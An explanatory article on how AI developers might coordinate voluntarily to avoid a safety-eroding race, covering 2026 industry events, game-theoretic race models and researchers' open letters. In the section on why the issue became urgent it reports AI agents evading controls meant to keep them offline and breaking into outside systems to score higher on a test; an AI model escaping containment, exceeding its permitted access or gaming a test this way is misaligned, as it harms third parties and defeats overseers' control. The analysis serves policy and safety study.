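# Voluntary coordination among AI developers to avoid a race

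## The race between AI developers and the kinds of voluntary coordination

Voluntary coordination among AI developers is the attempt by AI companies, and by people around them, to keep competition from eroding safety without waiting for a law. It ranges from an engineer signing an open letter to rival companies agreeing to stop training new models for some weeks. The companies involved are frontier developers, meaning those that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. In late 2026 they include Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google DeepMind; Meta; and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company, formerly xAI.

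Rivalry among AI developers creates race dynamics, in which each developer gains by arriving earlier and so spends less time or effort on safety. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell et al., 2019) argues that all developers would be better off if they cooperated, but each believes it does better by defecting. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) draws on this account but acknowledges that developers have some commercial reason to make safe products, at least where customers want them or costly regulation threatens. Competition may distort this incentive without removing it. It is also much easier to show that developers benefit from arriving early than to show that safety suffers as a result.

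### What the developers compete for

Developers compete for customers and for the capital, chips, data centers and skilled staff they need to build their next models. When Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026) reported that whichever of Anthropic and OpenAI listed first in the US would gain an immediate advantage in securing all of these resources. Anthropic listed first, on 19 November, and raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

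OpenAI stayed private, and reports of its reasons differ. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had too much safety work to do. *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* (Yeni Şafak) reports that OpenAI was waiting until 2027 to see how the market received its rival. Both may be true, and outsiders face the same difficulty with every kind of voluntary restraint because they can see the delay but have to guess at the motive.

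A lead in this market does not last. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that more than 80 percent of its last quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old. Yeni Şafak added that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had held the top of the market for long, and that open models (which anyone can download and run) trailed closed ones by only about four months, according to an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI. Meanwhile, Anthropic has committed since late 2025 to paying at least $417 billion to rent chips and servers, whatever happens to its sales.

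These figures make a pause look ruinous, but the revenue figure is weaker evidence for that than it seems. It measures how quickly customers move to Anthropic's newest models once those are available. A developer thinking of slowing down would need to know how many customers would have left for a competitor if the new model had come two months later, and the figure doesn't measure that.

### Why caution is costly and its benefits are shared

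Safety work means testing a model for dangerous abilities, fixing the problems found, monitoring how the model behaves in use, and protecting its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. All of this takes time, during which the developer earns nothing from the new model. It also uses computing power and engineers that could have made the model more capable. Felstead lists pooling computing power among the ways developers might help each other, partly because a firm short of resources may otherwise put safety last.

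Anthropic told investors that it had delayed the first and most expensive stage of training a new model by more than a month to strengthen its defences against theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described what may be the same delay, saying it would last at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News reported that Anthropic had by then moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 further employees. Smaller-scale research continued, which recovers part of the lost time. Yeni Şafak reported that the company also warned prospective shareholders that its precautions might let less careful rivals improve their models faster.

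The developer that takes such measures pays for them, but much of the benefit goes to others. An AI system that escapes control or helps a criminal can harm people who never dealt with its maker, as well as the maker's rivals. Anthropic warned investors in a filing that even if its own models did no harm, a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses" against the whole industry, as Boston 25 News reported in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic also warned that other companies might not adopt similar measures, which would leave risks that its own care could not fully remove, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

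This allows free-riding, in which a developer benefits from others' restraint without restraining itself. A developer that skips the extra six weeks still benefits from the public trust that more careful firms have earned, and it may also take their customers. The Axios article *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compared the developers' position to the textbook game in which two players each do best by betraying the other, but both end up worse off when both do so.

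Slowing down alone would put an AI developer at a disadvantage, but nobody outside the companies knows how large it would be, and the companies have an interest in making it sound prohibitive. Developers often conclude that no company can slow down alone, which is too strong. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, observe that the leading firms could in theory slow their models' progress at any time, but they list competition, profit, and a White House unwilling to lose its lead over China as obstacles. Anthropic did delay a training run, and it could afford to. The commentator thezvi notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company held $112.4 billion in cash at the end of June. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks an outright race for market share and investors' cash is a recipe for the worst outcomes, but points out that the firm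 calling most loudly for a slower race was winning it at the time.

### Promises, pauses and pace

A voluntary commitment is a public promise about conduct that no law requires and no court enforces as such. OpenAI's charter, for example, includes a promise to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project with compatible values that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do any intellectual task a person can) before OpenAI does. The clause does not name anyone outside OpenAI to decide when a rival qualifies.

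A conditional commitment is a promise to restrain oneself if named rivals do the same. The company making it risks little, because it is free to carry on if the others refuse. But if every company makes such a promise, they can all end up waiting for another to move first. thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as taking this kind of position, in which the company would admit outside evaluators whatever its rivals did but would slow down further only if the whole industry did. The six-week training delay that Amodei announced a month later does not fit that reading well, unless six weeks is too short to count as slowing down.

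Pausing means stopping a defined activity, such as training or releasing a model, for a time, while pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) did much to popularize the second term. It says that pacing does not mean halting training, but that companies should take enough time to make their models safe and let outsiders confirm it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still calls pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. A short pause can be a way of pacing, however, as Anthropic's six-week delay was. A developer's promise to "slow down" is therefore unclear unless the developer specifies which activity will stop and for how long, or how the slower pace could be measured.

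Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Whether it has begun depends on how much of this process AI must carry out to qualify. Amodei wrote in September that it was starting to happen across the industry. The following month, CBS News reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that AI did not yet have the capability. Both statements can be true if AI systems already do a large part of the work on their successors under human direction. The concern for coordination is that a developer whose models improve themselves could get far ahead of its rivals, and of its own safety tests, within a few months.

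### Who can coordinate

The companies can act most directly, since they decide what to train and when to release it. Their employees also have leverage, because the developers compete hard for a small number of skilled people. In July 2026, 1,171 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support the tools for a deliberate slowdown. Academic researchers design schemes that companies might adopt, such as Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's 2023 plan for coordinated pausing. They also study whether companies keep their commitments.

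The main industry body linking the firms is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit whose members in 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It funds safety research and runs an information-sharing arrangement, about which Felstead found very few public details. Independent research organisations such as METR and Redwood Research test models and investigate failures. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter in 2023 asking for a pause on the largest AI experiments. Amodei says that idea made little sense at the time because the models were too weak for anyone to learn much about the dangers from them.

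Governments are not volunteers in this sense, but they are usually involved. They can host a pledge, threaten to pass a law if the pledge fails, or prosecute the companies for making it.

### The tools

The means these actors use fall into six groups.

- Norms are shared expectations about how a responsible developer behaves, which researchers and employees spread through open letters, professional habit and open disapproval.
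- Copied company policies start when one developer publishes a rule for itself, such as a safety framework (a policy linking dangerous capabilities in its models to safeguards it must then have in place), and rivals adopt something similar.
- Joint pledges are promises that several developers make together and in the same words, usually before an audience of governments.
- Information sharing means that developers tell each other about incidents, near misses and safety methods, so that each need not learn from its own accident.
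- Agreements to slow down commit rivals to pausing or pacing together, so that none of them loses ground to another signatory.
- Outside checking gives people beyond the company's own management the means to judge its conduct, from public scorecards to the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access to a developer's systems and staff.

The boundaries between these kinds of coordination are not strict. Felstead uses finer categories, including joint testing, shared computing power and common technical standards, but he covers only dealings between developers, which leaves out most of what employees and campaigners do. A measure can also move from one category to another. Embedded evaluators began as a unilateral promise by Anthropic in September 2026, and within three weeks a joint accord at the White House advocated similar steps for the industry.

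A more important difference between the tools is how many companies must act before each has any effect. One developer can publish a policy alone and hope for a race to the top, in which one company's good safety practice pushes rivals to adopt it through hiring, customers and reputation. An agreement to slow down needs at least two parties, and it carries a legal risk because competitors who jointly hold back their products may look like a cartel. Some lawyers therefore propose a safe harbour, a legal rule that would protect defined kinds of safety cooperation between competitors from liability. Outside checking supports the other tools, because without it rivals can't tell whether a promise has been kept. For this reason, Amodei treats embedded evaluators as the step that makes any pacing commitment verifiable.

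### Why the matter became urgent in 2026

Two developments in 2026 made an old worry pressing. First, AI systems took over a growing part of the work of building AI. In June, Anthropic disclosed that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of its internal code, and its prospectus makes a similar point about research, "including our safety research," according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Second, in July, OpenAI lost control of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) during internal tests of their hacking skill. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Axios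 reported that the agents were trying to score higher on the test, and named a second victim, Modal Labs. OpenAI had missed several warning signs in the weeks before, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and it later published a technical report alongside an outside analysis by METR and Redwood Research. Amodei concedes that no one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he argues that a more capable swarm of agents with the same disposition could have done catastrophic harm, and that every frontier developer should act as if the incident had happened to it.

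The companies' leaders responded with unusual agreement. On 12 September Amodei called for a slower pace, and within nine hours Musk, Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had endorsed the direction. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, the appeal was a bid for rules that only the largest companies could afford. Berkowitz saw another obstacle in China, where nobody was having the same change of heart. The White House accord followed on 29 September. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reported that eleven weeks after Amodei's essay there were still no new laws and no real enforcement. Amodei himself was now arguing that only a legal mandate could ensure that every company complied. Until one exists, most of the available tools are voluntary. Which of them change what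 developers do, and what is the evidence?

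## Why restraint breaks down in a race, and when it can hold

Suppose two developers each choose between being careful, which takes longer, and racing. If both are careful, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 1, because neither gains a lead and both face more danger. If only one races, it gets 4 and its careful rival gets 0. The numbers are invented, and for now only their order matters.

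| | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 3 each | developer 0, rival 4 |
| Developer races | developer 4, rival 0 | 1 each |

Racing is what game theorists call a dominant choice, meaning it is better whatever the rival does. A developer that races gets 4 instead of 3 against a careful rival, and 1 instead of 0 against a racing one. Both developers therefore race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had been careful. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and Axios compared the companies' position to it. A bare promise to be careful doesn't help, because the developer that made it still gains by breaking it.

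A developer that races alone might cause a disaster that ruins its own business along with everyone else's. If this risk lowers its payoff from 4 to 2 and the other payoffs stay the same, care becomes the best reply to a careful rival, since 3 beats 2. Mutual care is then an equilibrium, meaning that neither developer gains by changing its choice alone. Mutual racing is still an equilibrium too, because a developer that is careful alone gets 0 rather than 1. Each developer is therefore willing to be careful if it is confident enough that the other will be. If it thinks the other will be careful with probability p, its expected payoff is 3p from care and 2p + (1 − p) from racing, so care is better when p exceeds one half.

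Restraint in a prisoner's dilemma requires something that changes the payoffs, such as a penalty, while in an assurance game believable information about the rival's intentions is enough. Company leaders' public statements are not conclusive evidence of which game they are in. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 in which Demis Hassabis said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and Dario Amodei agreed. A player in either game would say the same, because mutual restraint has a payoff of 3 and a mutual race has a payoff of 1 in both. Amodei then said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get, which fits the prisoner's dilemma better, because players who need only assurance have little use for enforcement.

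*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the prisoner's dilemma reading. It argues that racing raises several kinds of risk, that supporters of racing may overestimate its benefits, and that when one side races, its opponents become more likely to race too. If so, racing may not serve even the racer's own interest. In the terms used here, the dispute is over whether the lone racer's payoff is above or below 3, and nobody has measured that payoff.

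### Restraint over many rounds

Developers face each other again with every new model, which gives even the players of the first game a reason for restraint. Suppose each developer stays careful until it discovers that the other has cheated, then races permanently. Let δ be the weight a developer puts on the next round's payoff compared with this round's, so δ = 0.9 means a payoff next round is worth 90 percent of the same payoff now. Let k be the number of rounds it takes to discover cheating.

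A cheat gets 4 instead of 3 for k rounds, and then 1 instead of 3 in every later round. Call the temptation payoff T (here 4), the reward for mutual care R (3) and the payoff when both race P (1). Staying careful is worth R/(1 − δ) in total, while cheating is worth [T(1 − δ^k) + Pδ^k]/(1 − δ). Restraint holds when the first is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to

δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

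The right-hand side is one third. If a developer discovers cheating after one round, δ must be at least 0.33, which takes little patience. If discovery takes three rounds, δ must be at least 0.69, the cube root of one third. If it takes twelve rounds, δ must be at least 0.91.

This assumes that the race goes on forever. Suppose instead that each round has a chance q of being the last, say because one developer pulls too far ahead for the others to matter. Punishment is then possible only if another round follows, so the weight on the next round falls from δ to δ(1 − q).

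| Chance that the race ends each round | δ needed if discovery takes one round | δ needed if discovery takes three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| 20 percent | 0.42 | 0.87 |
| 40 percent | 0.56 | impossible |

Once the chance of an early end exceeds about 31 percent, no amount of patience can sustain restraint with a three-round delay. The table is also optimistic, because it keeps the temptation payoff, T, at 4. If cheating might win a developer most of the market permanently, T could be 10, and the required δ would rise to 0.78 with a one-round delay and 0.92 with a three-round delay, even with no chance of an early end. Recursive self-improvement could raise both the chance of an early end and T, because it could shorten the race and enlarge the prize.

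Meeting the condition makes restraint possible but not certain, because two developers who expect each other to race will still race. The threat is also crude, since a false alarm would set off the race just as real cheating would, and the punishment endangers the developer that carries it out as well.

### Five factors, and a penalty for broken promises

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three were at OpenAI, names five factors that make cooperation on safety more likely. The paper has no formal model, but its factors closely match the parts of the payoff table.

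- High trust means that each developer thinks it likely that the others will be careful.
- Shared upside means that mutual care pays well, which raises the 3.
- Low exposure means that a developer loses little if its care is not returned, which raises the 0.
- Low advantage means that a developer gains little from exploiting the care of others, which lowers the 4.
- Shared downside means that everyone does badly if everyone races, which lowers the 1.

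Limiting what a careful developer loses when its rival races helps start cooperation more than it helps sustain it. In the assurance game, raising the careful developer's payoff in that case from 0 to 0.5 lowers how confident each developer must be in the other's restraint, from one half to one third. But this payoff does not appear in the condition for sustaining cooperation in repeated play, because a developer deciding whether to cheat does not care what its victim loses.

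Askell and colleagues describe the race more cautiously than many who cite them. They accept that being first may bring no lasting advantage, since a late entrant can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and they say their analysis covers the more pessimistic cases. They also doubt that AI development has a finish line. It may be a perpetual race to stay ahead, which would mean a small q in the repeated game. They assume for the sake of argument that companies care only about profit, but they find this implausible and warn that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling.

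A penalty directly reduces the temptation to cheat. The Anh Han and several co-authors have studied penalties with evolutionary game theory, in which strategies that earn more spread because others copy them, so players need little foresight. They start from the model in *To regulate or not* (2019), where teams need a certain number of rounds to reach a dominant AI system. A safe team pays a cost c in every round and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe team pays nothing and moves at some higher speed s. In *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), the teams divide a market benefit b along the way, in proportion to their speed. Two safe teams get b/2 − c each, and an unsafe team facing a safe one gets sb/(s + 1). Two unsafe teams get b/2 each, which is more than two safe teams get, so safety is worth its cost only because of the risk of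 disaster.

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, find that penalizing every team that takes risks can do harm, because it also suppresses risk-taking that would have benefited society. In their alternative, teams can choose whether to sign an agreement to act safely, and only those that sign and then break it are penalized. This produced good outcomes for society in every short-race scenario they considered, whether other teams or an institution imposed the penalty. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), an overview of this line of work, adds that there is less need for regulation when some teams have far more connections and influence than others.

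The result applies to agreements that are voluntary to join but binding once signed. In the first payoff table, a penalty of more than 1 on a signatory that races alone would bring its payoff below 3 and make mutual care an equilibrium. Someone must therefore detect violations and penalize the violator. The voluntary commitments that AI developers have made so far mostly lack such enforcement, so the result should not be read as support for pledges of that kind.

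There is a little evidence on how people behave in such a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Unsafe development was faster and paid more immediately, but it increased the participant's own risk, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. Early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind all contributed to unsafe choices, which attitudes to risk alone could not explain. The paper concludes that policy should reduce competitive pressure. That may be right, but the experiment varied only the maximum risk, so it could not test the effect of less competition. Participants also bore the risk of their own unsafe choices, unlike frontier AI developers, whose risks fall largely on others.

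### More rivals, more hostility, more knowledge

The oldest formal model of an AI race, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), treats it as a single contest in which n teams try to build the first transformative AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and μ, then picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad to it as a disaster.

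If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), or full safety if that exceeds 1, where n is the number of teams, e is the enmity between them, and μ is how much skill counts in the race relative to skimping on safety. With μ = 1, two fully hostile teams therefore run a 50 percent risk of disaster, and five run an 80 percent risk. Halving the enmity between the two teams removes their risk. Where risk remains, a higher μ also reduces it, because teams gain less by skimping on safety.

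In this model, knowing more about teams' capabilities generally raises the risk of disaster. With two fully hostile teams and μ = 2, the calculated risk is zero when nobody knows any capabilities, 33 percent when each team knows only its own, and 42 percent when every team knows everyone's. A team that knows a rival is close behind has reason to cut safety to stay ahead. But when hostility is low and capability counts for little, full public knowledge can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability. When teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, adding teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

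Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by sharing technology, agreeing on common aims or merging projects. In their model, a team has no time to respond to what it learns except by cutting its own safety, so the model cannot show whether knowing how a rival behaves would help enforce a promise.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar conclusion about the number of rivals in a different way. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same pool of resources, the industry puts more of it into speed, and artificial general intelligence (AGI) is more likely to be catastrophic when it arrives. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but whether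 this raises or lowers the risk depends on whether the market is above or below that size. Mergers and devices that let firms commit themselves can improve outcomes in some of the cases they study.

### What a month of delay is worth

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to estimate how much the outcomes of racing and coordination differ. The paper considers three developers passing through a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. A developer that goes slower arrives later but gives safety research more time, which lowers the danger at every later stage. A catastrophe at any developer destroys the business of all three.

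Gan's central quantity is a hurdle, the amount by which one more month of delay must reduce the cumulative hazard before a developer will accept it. (Cumulative hazard is the sum of the monthly hazards, and a hazard of 1 percent a month for a year gives about an 11 percent chance of catastrophe.) Under a common rule that slows every developer equally, the only drawback of delay in the model is a longer wait for the payoff. Gan measures this drawback with the discount rate r, set at 0.25 percent a month. Some developer wins the commercial prize whatever the common pace, so the prize doesn't affect the decision.

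A developer choosing for itself sees a different trade. When it speeds up, the extra danger threatens all N developers, but it counts only the threat to itself, one Nth of the total. It keeps the whole benefit of the month saved. That benefit is r plus a better chance at the prize, worth κ(N − 1)π/N, where κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning and π is the prize's share of the total value at stake. Setting one Nth of the hazard against this benefit, and multiplying both by N, gives the racing hurdle:

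Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

With three developers, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the first term is 0.75 percent a month and the second is 7.5 percent. Their sum, which Gan rounds to 8.3 percent, is 33 times the hurdle under a common rule. A racing developer therefore turns down many months of delay that the three would accept together. In the model, racing developers put half their computing power into capability research, finish the takeoff period in 18 months and face a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they would put in only 0.06 percent, nearly stopping that research. The takeoff period would then last 69 months, and the risk would be 6 percent.

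These inputs are scenario judgements rather than estimates. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan assumed the 50 percent research share and then chose κ so that racing developers would pick it. All three figures for racing are assumptions, and only the figures for the common rule are results. The large role of the prize is also partly built in, since κ is set to account for whatever speed the other terms can't explain. When Gan starts from a 25 percent risk, the racing hurdle falls to 1.7 percent a month, about seven times the common rule's, and the common rule brings the risk down to 3.8 percent. The racing hurdle is still higher, but the gap is much smaller. If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ reproduces the assumed behaviour. The benefit of delay also depends on safety research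 making real progress in the extra time. If it made none, developers wouldn't slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

Gan also works out what happens when one of three developers restrains itself and the other two respond as they like. Before the restraint, each devotes 50 percent of its computing power to capability research, and the risk is 75 percent.

| Restrained developer's research share | Each rival's research share | Risk if one developer is restrained | Risk if all follow the same limit | Part of the common rule's gain achieved |
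|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 percent | 35 percent | 57 percent | 6 percent | 27 percent |
| 5 percent | 44 percent | 65 percent | 40 percent | 28 percent |
| 10 percent | 46 percent | 68 percent | 52 percent | 30 percent |

Gan rightly concludes that one developer's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, but the table shows that acting alone can still help. If one of the three developers nearly stops, the risk falls by 18 percentage points, and its rivals slow down too. But if a developer holds back only slightly, its rivals slow down only when the prize is large compared with what every surviving developer keeps, and speed up when it is small. Gan's baseline is exactly on the boundary between these two cases.

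Adding developers also raises the risk in this model. Two racing developers have a hurdle of 5.0 percent and run a 53 percent risk. Four have a hurdle of 10.6 percent, devote all the computing power the model allows to capability research, and run an 81 percent risk. These figures assume that an extra developer adds no danger of its own at a given pace. If each one does add danger, developers may race less hard as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

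Gan's most surprising result is that developers would slow to the coordinated pace, without any agreement about speed, if they all published their capability findings immediately and in full. None could get ahead, so they would have no prize to compete for. Each developer's research would also affect everyone's arrival at advanced AI and everyone's danger in the same proportion, so each would weigh the two as a common rule does. Real releases are late and incomplete, and Gan notes that they also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. The model's catastrophe is a loss of control over AI, so the result also ignores criminal use of published findings. The result shows that the ability to keep a lead private drives much of the race, but it is a weak argument for publishing everything.

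Gan applies the same model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose audits cover safety but set no limit on speed. In the model, the Accord does not slow the race, because each developer still gains as much as before from going faster. Audits could still reduce the risk by making developers do more safety work. If every developer raised the share of computing power it spends on safety from 5 to 25 percent, the risk would fall from 75 to 53.6 percent, even though a rise in capability research from 50 to 75 percent of computing power would offset part of the gain. This is a larger reduction than one developer achieves by almost stopping. The model does not predict whether the Accord will lead to anything like a fivefold increase in safety work.

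### Hidden progress and distrust

Gan also finds that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold, since each developer would gain by speeding up again. But the model assumes that developers choose one research share for the whole takeoff period, so they cannot react to a rival's cheating. Restraint in the repeated game depended on the threat of such a reaction.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each choose any speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing) at any moment. Safety research advances at a steady speed g, between 0 and 1. A disaster that ends both firms' profits can happen only while the leading firm's capability is above the level that safety research has reached. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate β. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single number for how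 dangerous it is to race ahead of safety.

When the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms do not pace. Both earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so this is not a prisoner's dilemma, and only outsiders would want them to slow down. Between that value and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria, and the firms prefer pacing but each needs assurance that the other will pace too. Above (1 − g)α, pacing remains an equilibrium, but racing at all times does not. In an example with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. At an effective hazard of 0.9, a leader that slows down beside a rival that never does earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 from racing. That difference of about 1.5 percent is enough to keep both firms racing when each expects the other to race. Faster safety research widens the range in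 which pacing can hold.

Firms usually have more capable models in-house than the ones they have released. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a model and revealing it, which lets a firm race unseen and build a lasting lead before its rival reacts. Pacing fails with any delay if the hazard is low and survives any delay if it is high. If the hazard is intermediate and there is a cap on how dangerous the race can become, pacing survives only when the delay is below a certain limit. The delay has the same effect as the number of rounds k in the repeated game. Firms can therefore gain from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance through an embedded evaluator.

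However, faster news is not always better. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* assumes that each firm can stop only once, permanently, and that the danger comes from developing AI further rather than from having it. If firms see immediately when a rival stops, they all stop by a definite point. If the news travels too slowly, racing forever can become self-enforcing, and disaster is then eventually certain. The paper also considers the possibility that a rival will never stop. When firms have little trust that their rivals are willing to stop, they always race to disaster. With moderate trust, they may either stop together or race forever. With high trust, two firms willing to stop are unlikely to race forever.

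If firms learn sooner that a rival has stopped, stopping first is safer, because a willing rival will soon follow. But a firm also loses less by continuing until it sees its rival stop, which undermines a plan to stop together on an agreed date. In one example, a firm puts the chance that its rival would ever stop at about one in twelve. Stopping together is possible if news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average, and stopping first is worthwhile if it takes less than about 0.6. Neither works between those delays, so a modest improvement in monitoring could make restraint less likely where trust is low.

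### Where the models agree and where they differ

The most consistent result across the models is that restraint is easier when a lead is worth less and when a disaster would harm the racer more. Restraint becomes easier with lower enmity in *Racing to the Precipice*, a smaller prize in Gan's model, and a higher hazard in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Cheating must also hurt the cheater soon enough to matter, whether through a penalty, as in the work of Han and colleagues, or through the rival's return to racing, as in the repeated game. In most of the models, restraint is also easier with fewer rivals, with the exceptions already noted. Conditions that can sustain restraint can often sustain racing too, so developers need grounds to expect restraint from each other as well as an interest in it.

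The two models differ mainly on how information affects danger. Armstrong and colleagues find that knowing a rival's capabilities increases danger, while Fudenberg and Koh find that hiding them does. Both results can hold because a team in the first model that learns its rival is close can only cut safety, while a firm in the second can make its own restraint depend on what it sees. Publishing how far ahead each developer is could therefore encourage a race if developers have no agreement, but help prevent one if they do.

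The models also differ on whether a purely voluntary agreement on speed can last. It fails in Gan's model, works in Han and colleagues' model if violators face a penalty, and works in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* if the danger is high enough and discovery is quick enough. The answer depends on whether developers can detect a rival's acceleration and respond before the lead becomes permanent. If a takeoff lasts years, they may have several chances to do so. If it lasts a few months, Gan's assumption that each developer in effect chooses its pace only once may be more realistic.

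## Shared norms and open letters among researchers and employees

Developers in an assurance game restrain themselves once each is confident enough that the others will. Shared norms and open letters are the easiest way to build that confidence, because they require no contracts or inspectors and a few researchers can start them without asking management.

A norm can hold without an enforcer when people have stated what they expect, can see who complies, and think less of those who don't. AI developers care about their reputation partly because they compete for researchers, who can refuse to work for a company they don't respect. In the payoff table, a loss of reputation lowers the 4 that a developer gets by racing alone, though by an uncertain amount and only for conduct that outsiders can see.

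An open letter can attract signatures, change a company's written policy, or change what a company does. Press reports concentrate on the signatures, probably because they are easy to count.

### Why one signature can decide the outcome

People often decide whether to sign a letter by looking at how many others have. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modelled such decisions in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), using a riot as his example, and the same model applies to a letter. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must have signed before that person will. If 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 signs first. That signature is enough for the person with threshold 1, two signatures are enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 sign.

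If one person's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first person still signs, but nobody is willing to be second, and the letter ends with one signature. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. More generally, if F(r) is the number of people with a threshold of r or lower, signatures grow from r to F(r) and stop at the first r where F(r) = r. In the original group, F(r) is r + 1 until everyone has signed, whereas after the change F(1) = 1.

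A short list of names is therefore poor evidence that few people agree. Anonymity can lengthen the list because an employer cannot punish signatories it cannot identify, so people are willing to sign after fewer others have. If the person whose threshold rose to 2 would sign anonymously after only one other person, all 100 people sign, as they did before that threshold rose. The organisers still have to check that anonymous signatories work where they claim to, or the count will persuade nobody.

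Conditional signatures help even if nobody's threshold changes. Each person privately tells an organiser how many others must sign, and the organiser publishes the longest list on which everyone's condition is met. In the second group, all 100 names can be published at once, because nobody needs more than 99 others. When people in that group sign one at a time, the list stops at one name because no one else's condition is met. Companies could use the same method to avoid waiting for each other to move first, if they trusted whoever held their conditions.

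### From Asilomar to GPT-2

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute gathered AI researchers at Asilomar in California. They adopted 23 principles, keeping only those that at least 90 percent of participants supported. One was that teams developing AI should cooperate actively to avoid cutting corners on safety standards. Demis Hassabis and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, signed the principles, and California's legislature endorsed them the following year. But the principle on cutting corners did not specify a standard, so an outsider could not show that a team had broken it.

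In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually convincing text, but released only the smallest version because it feared that people would use the larger ones for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI hoped its example would establish a norm, but others were free to ignore it, and in August two graduate students from Brown University released their own replica of the full model.

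Some publication norms followed. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, began requiring authors to discuss the broader impact of their work. In 2021 the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies, published recommendations for releasing risky research responsibly. But the lasting practice at several frontier developers was to keep their best models closed. OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 in 2020 without releasing the model, and in 2023 it withheld even the size and design of GPT-4, citing both competition and safety.

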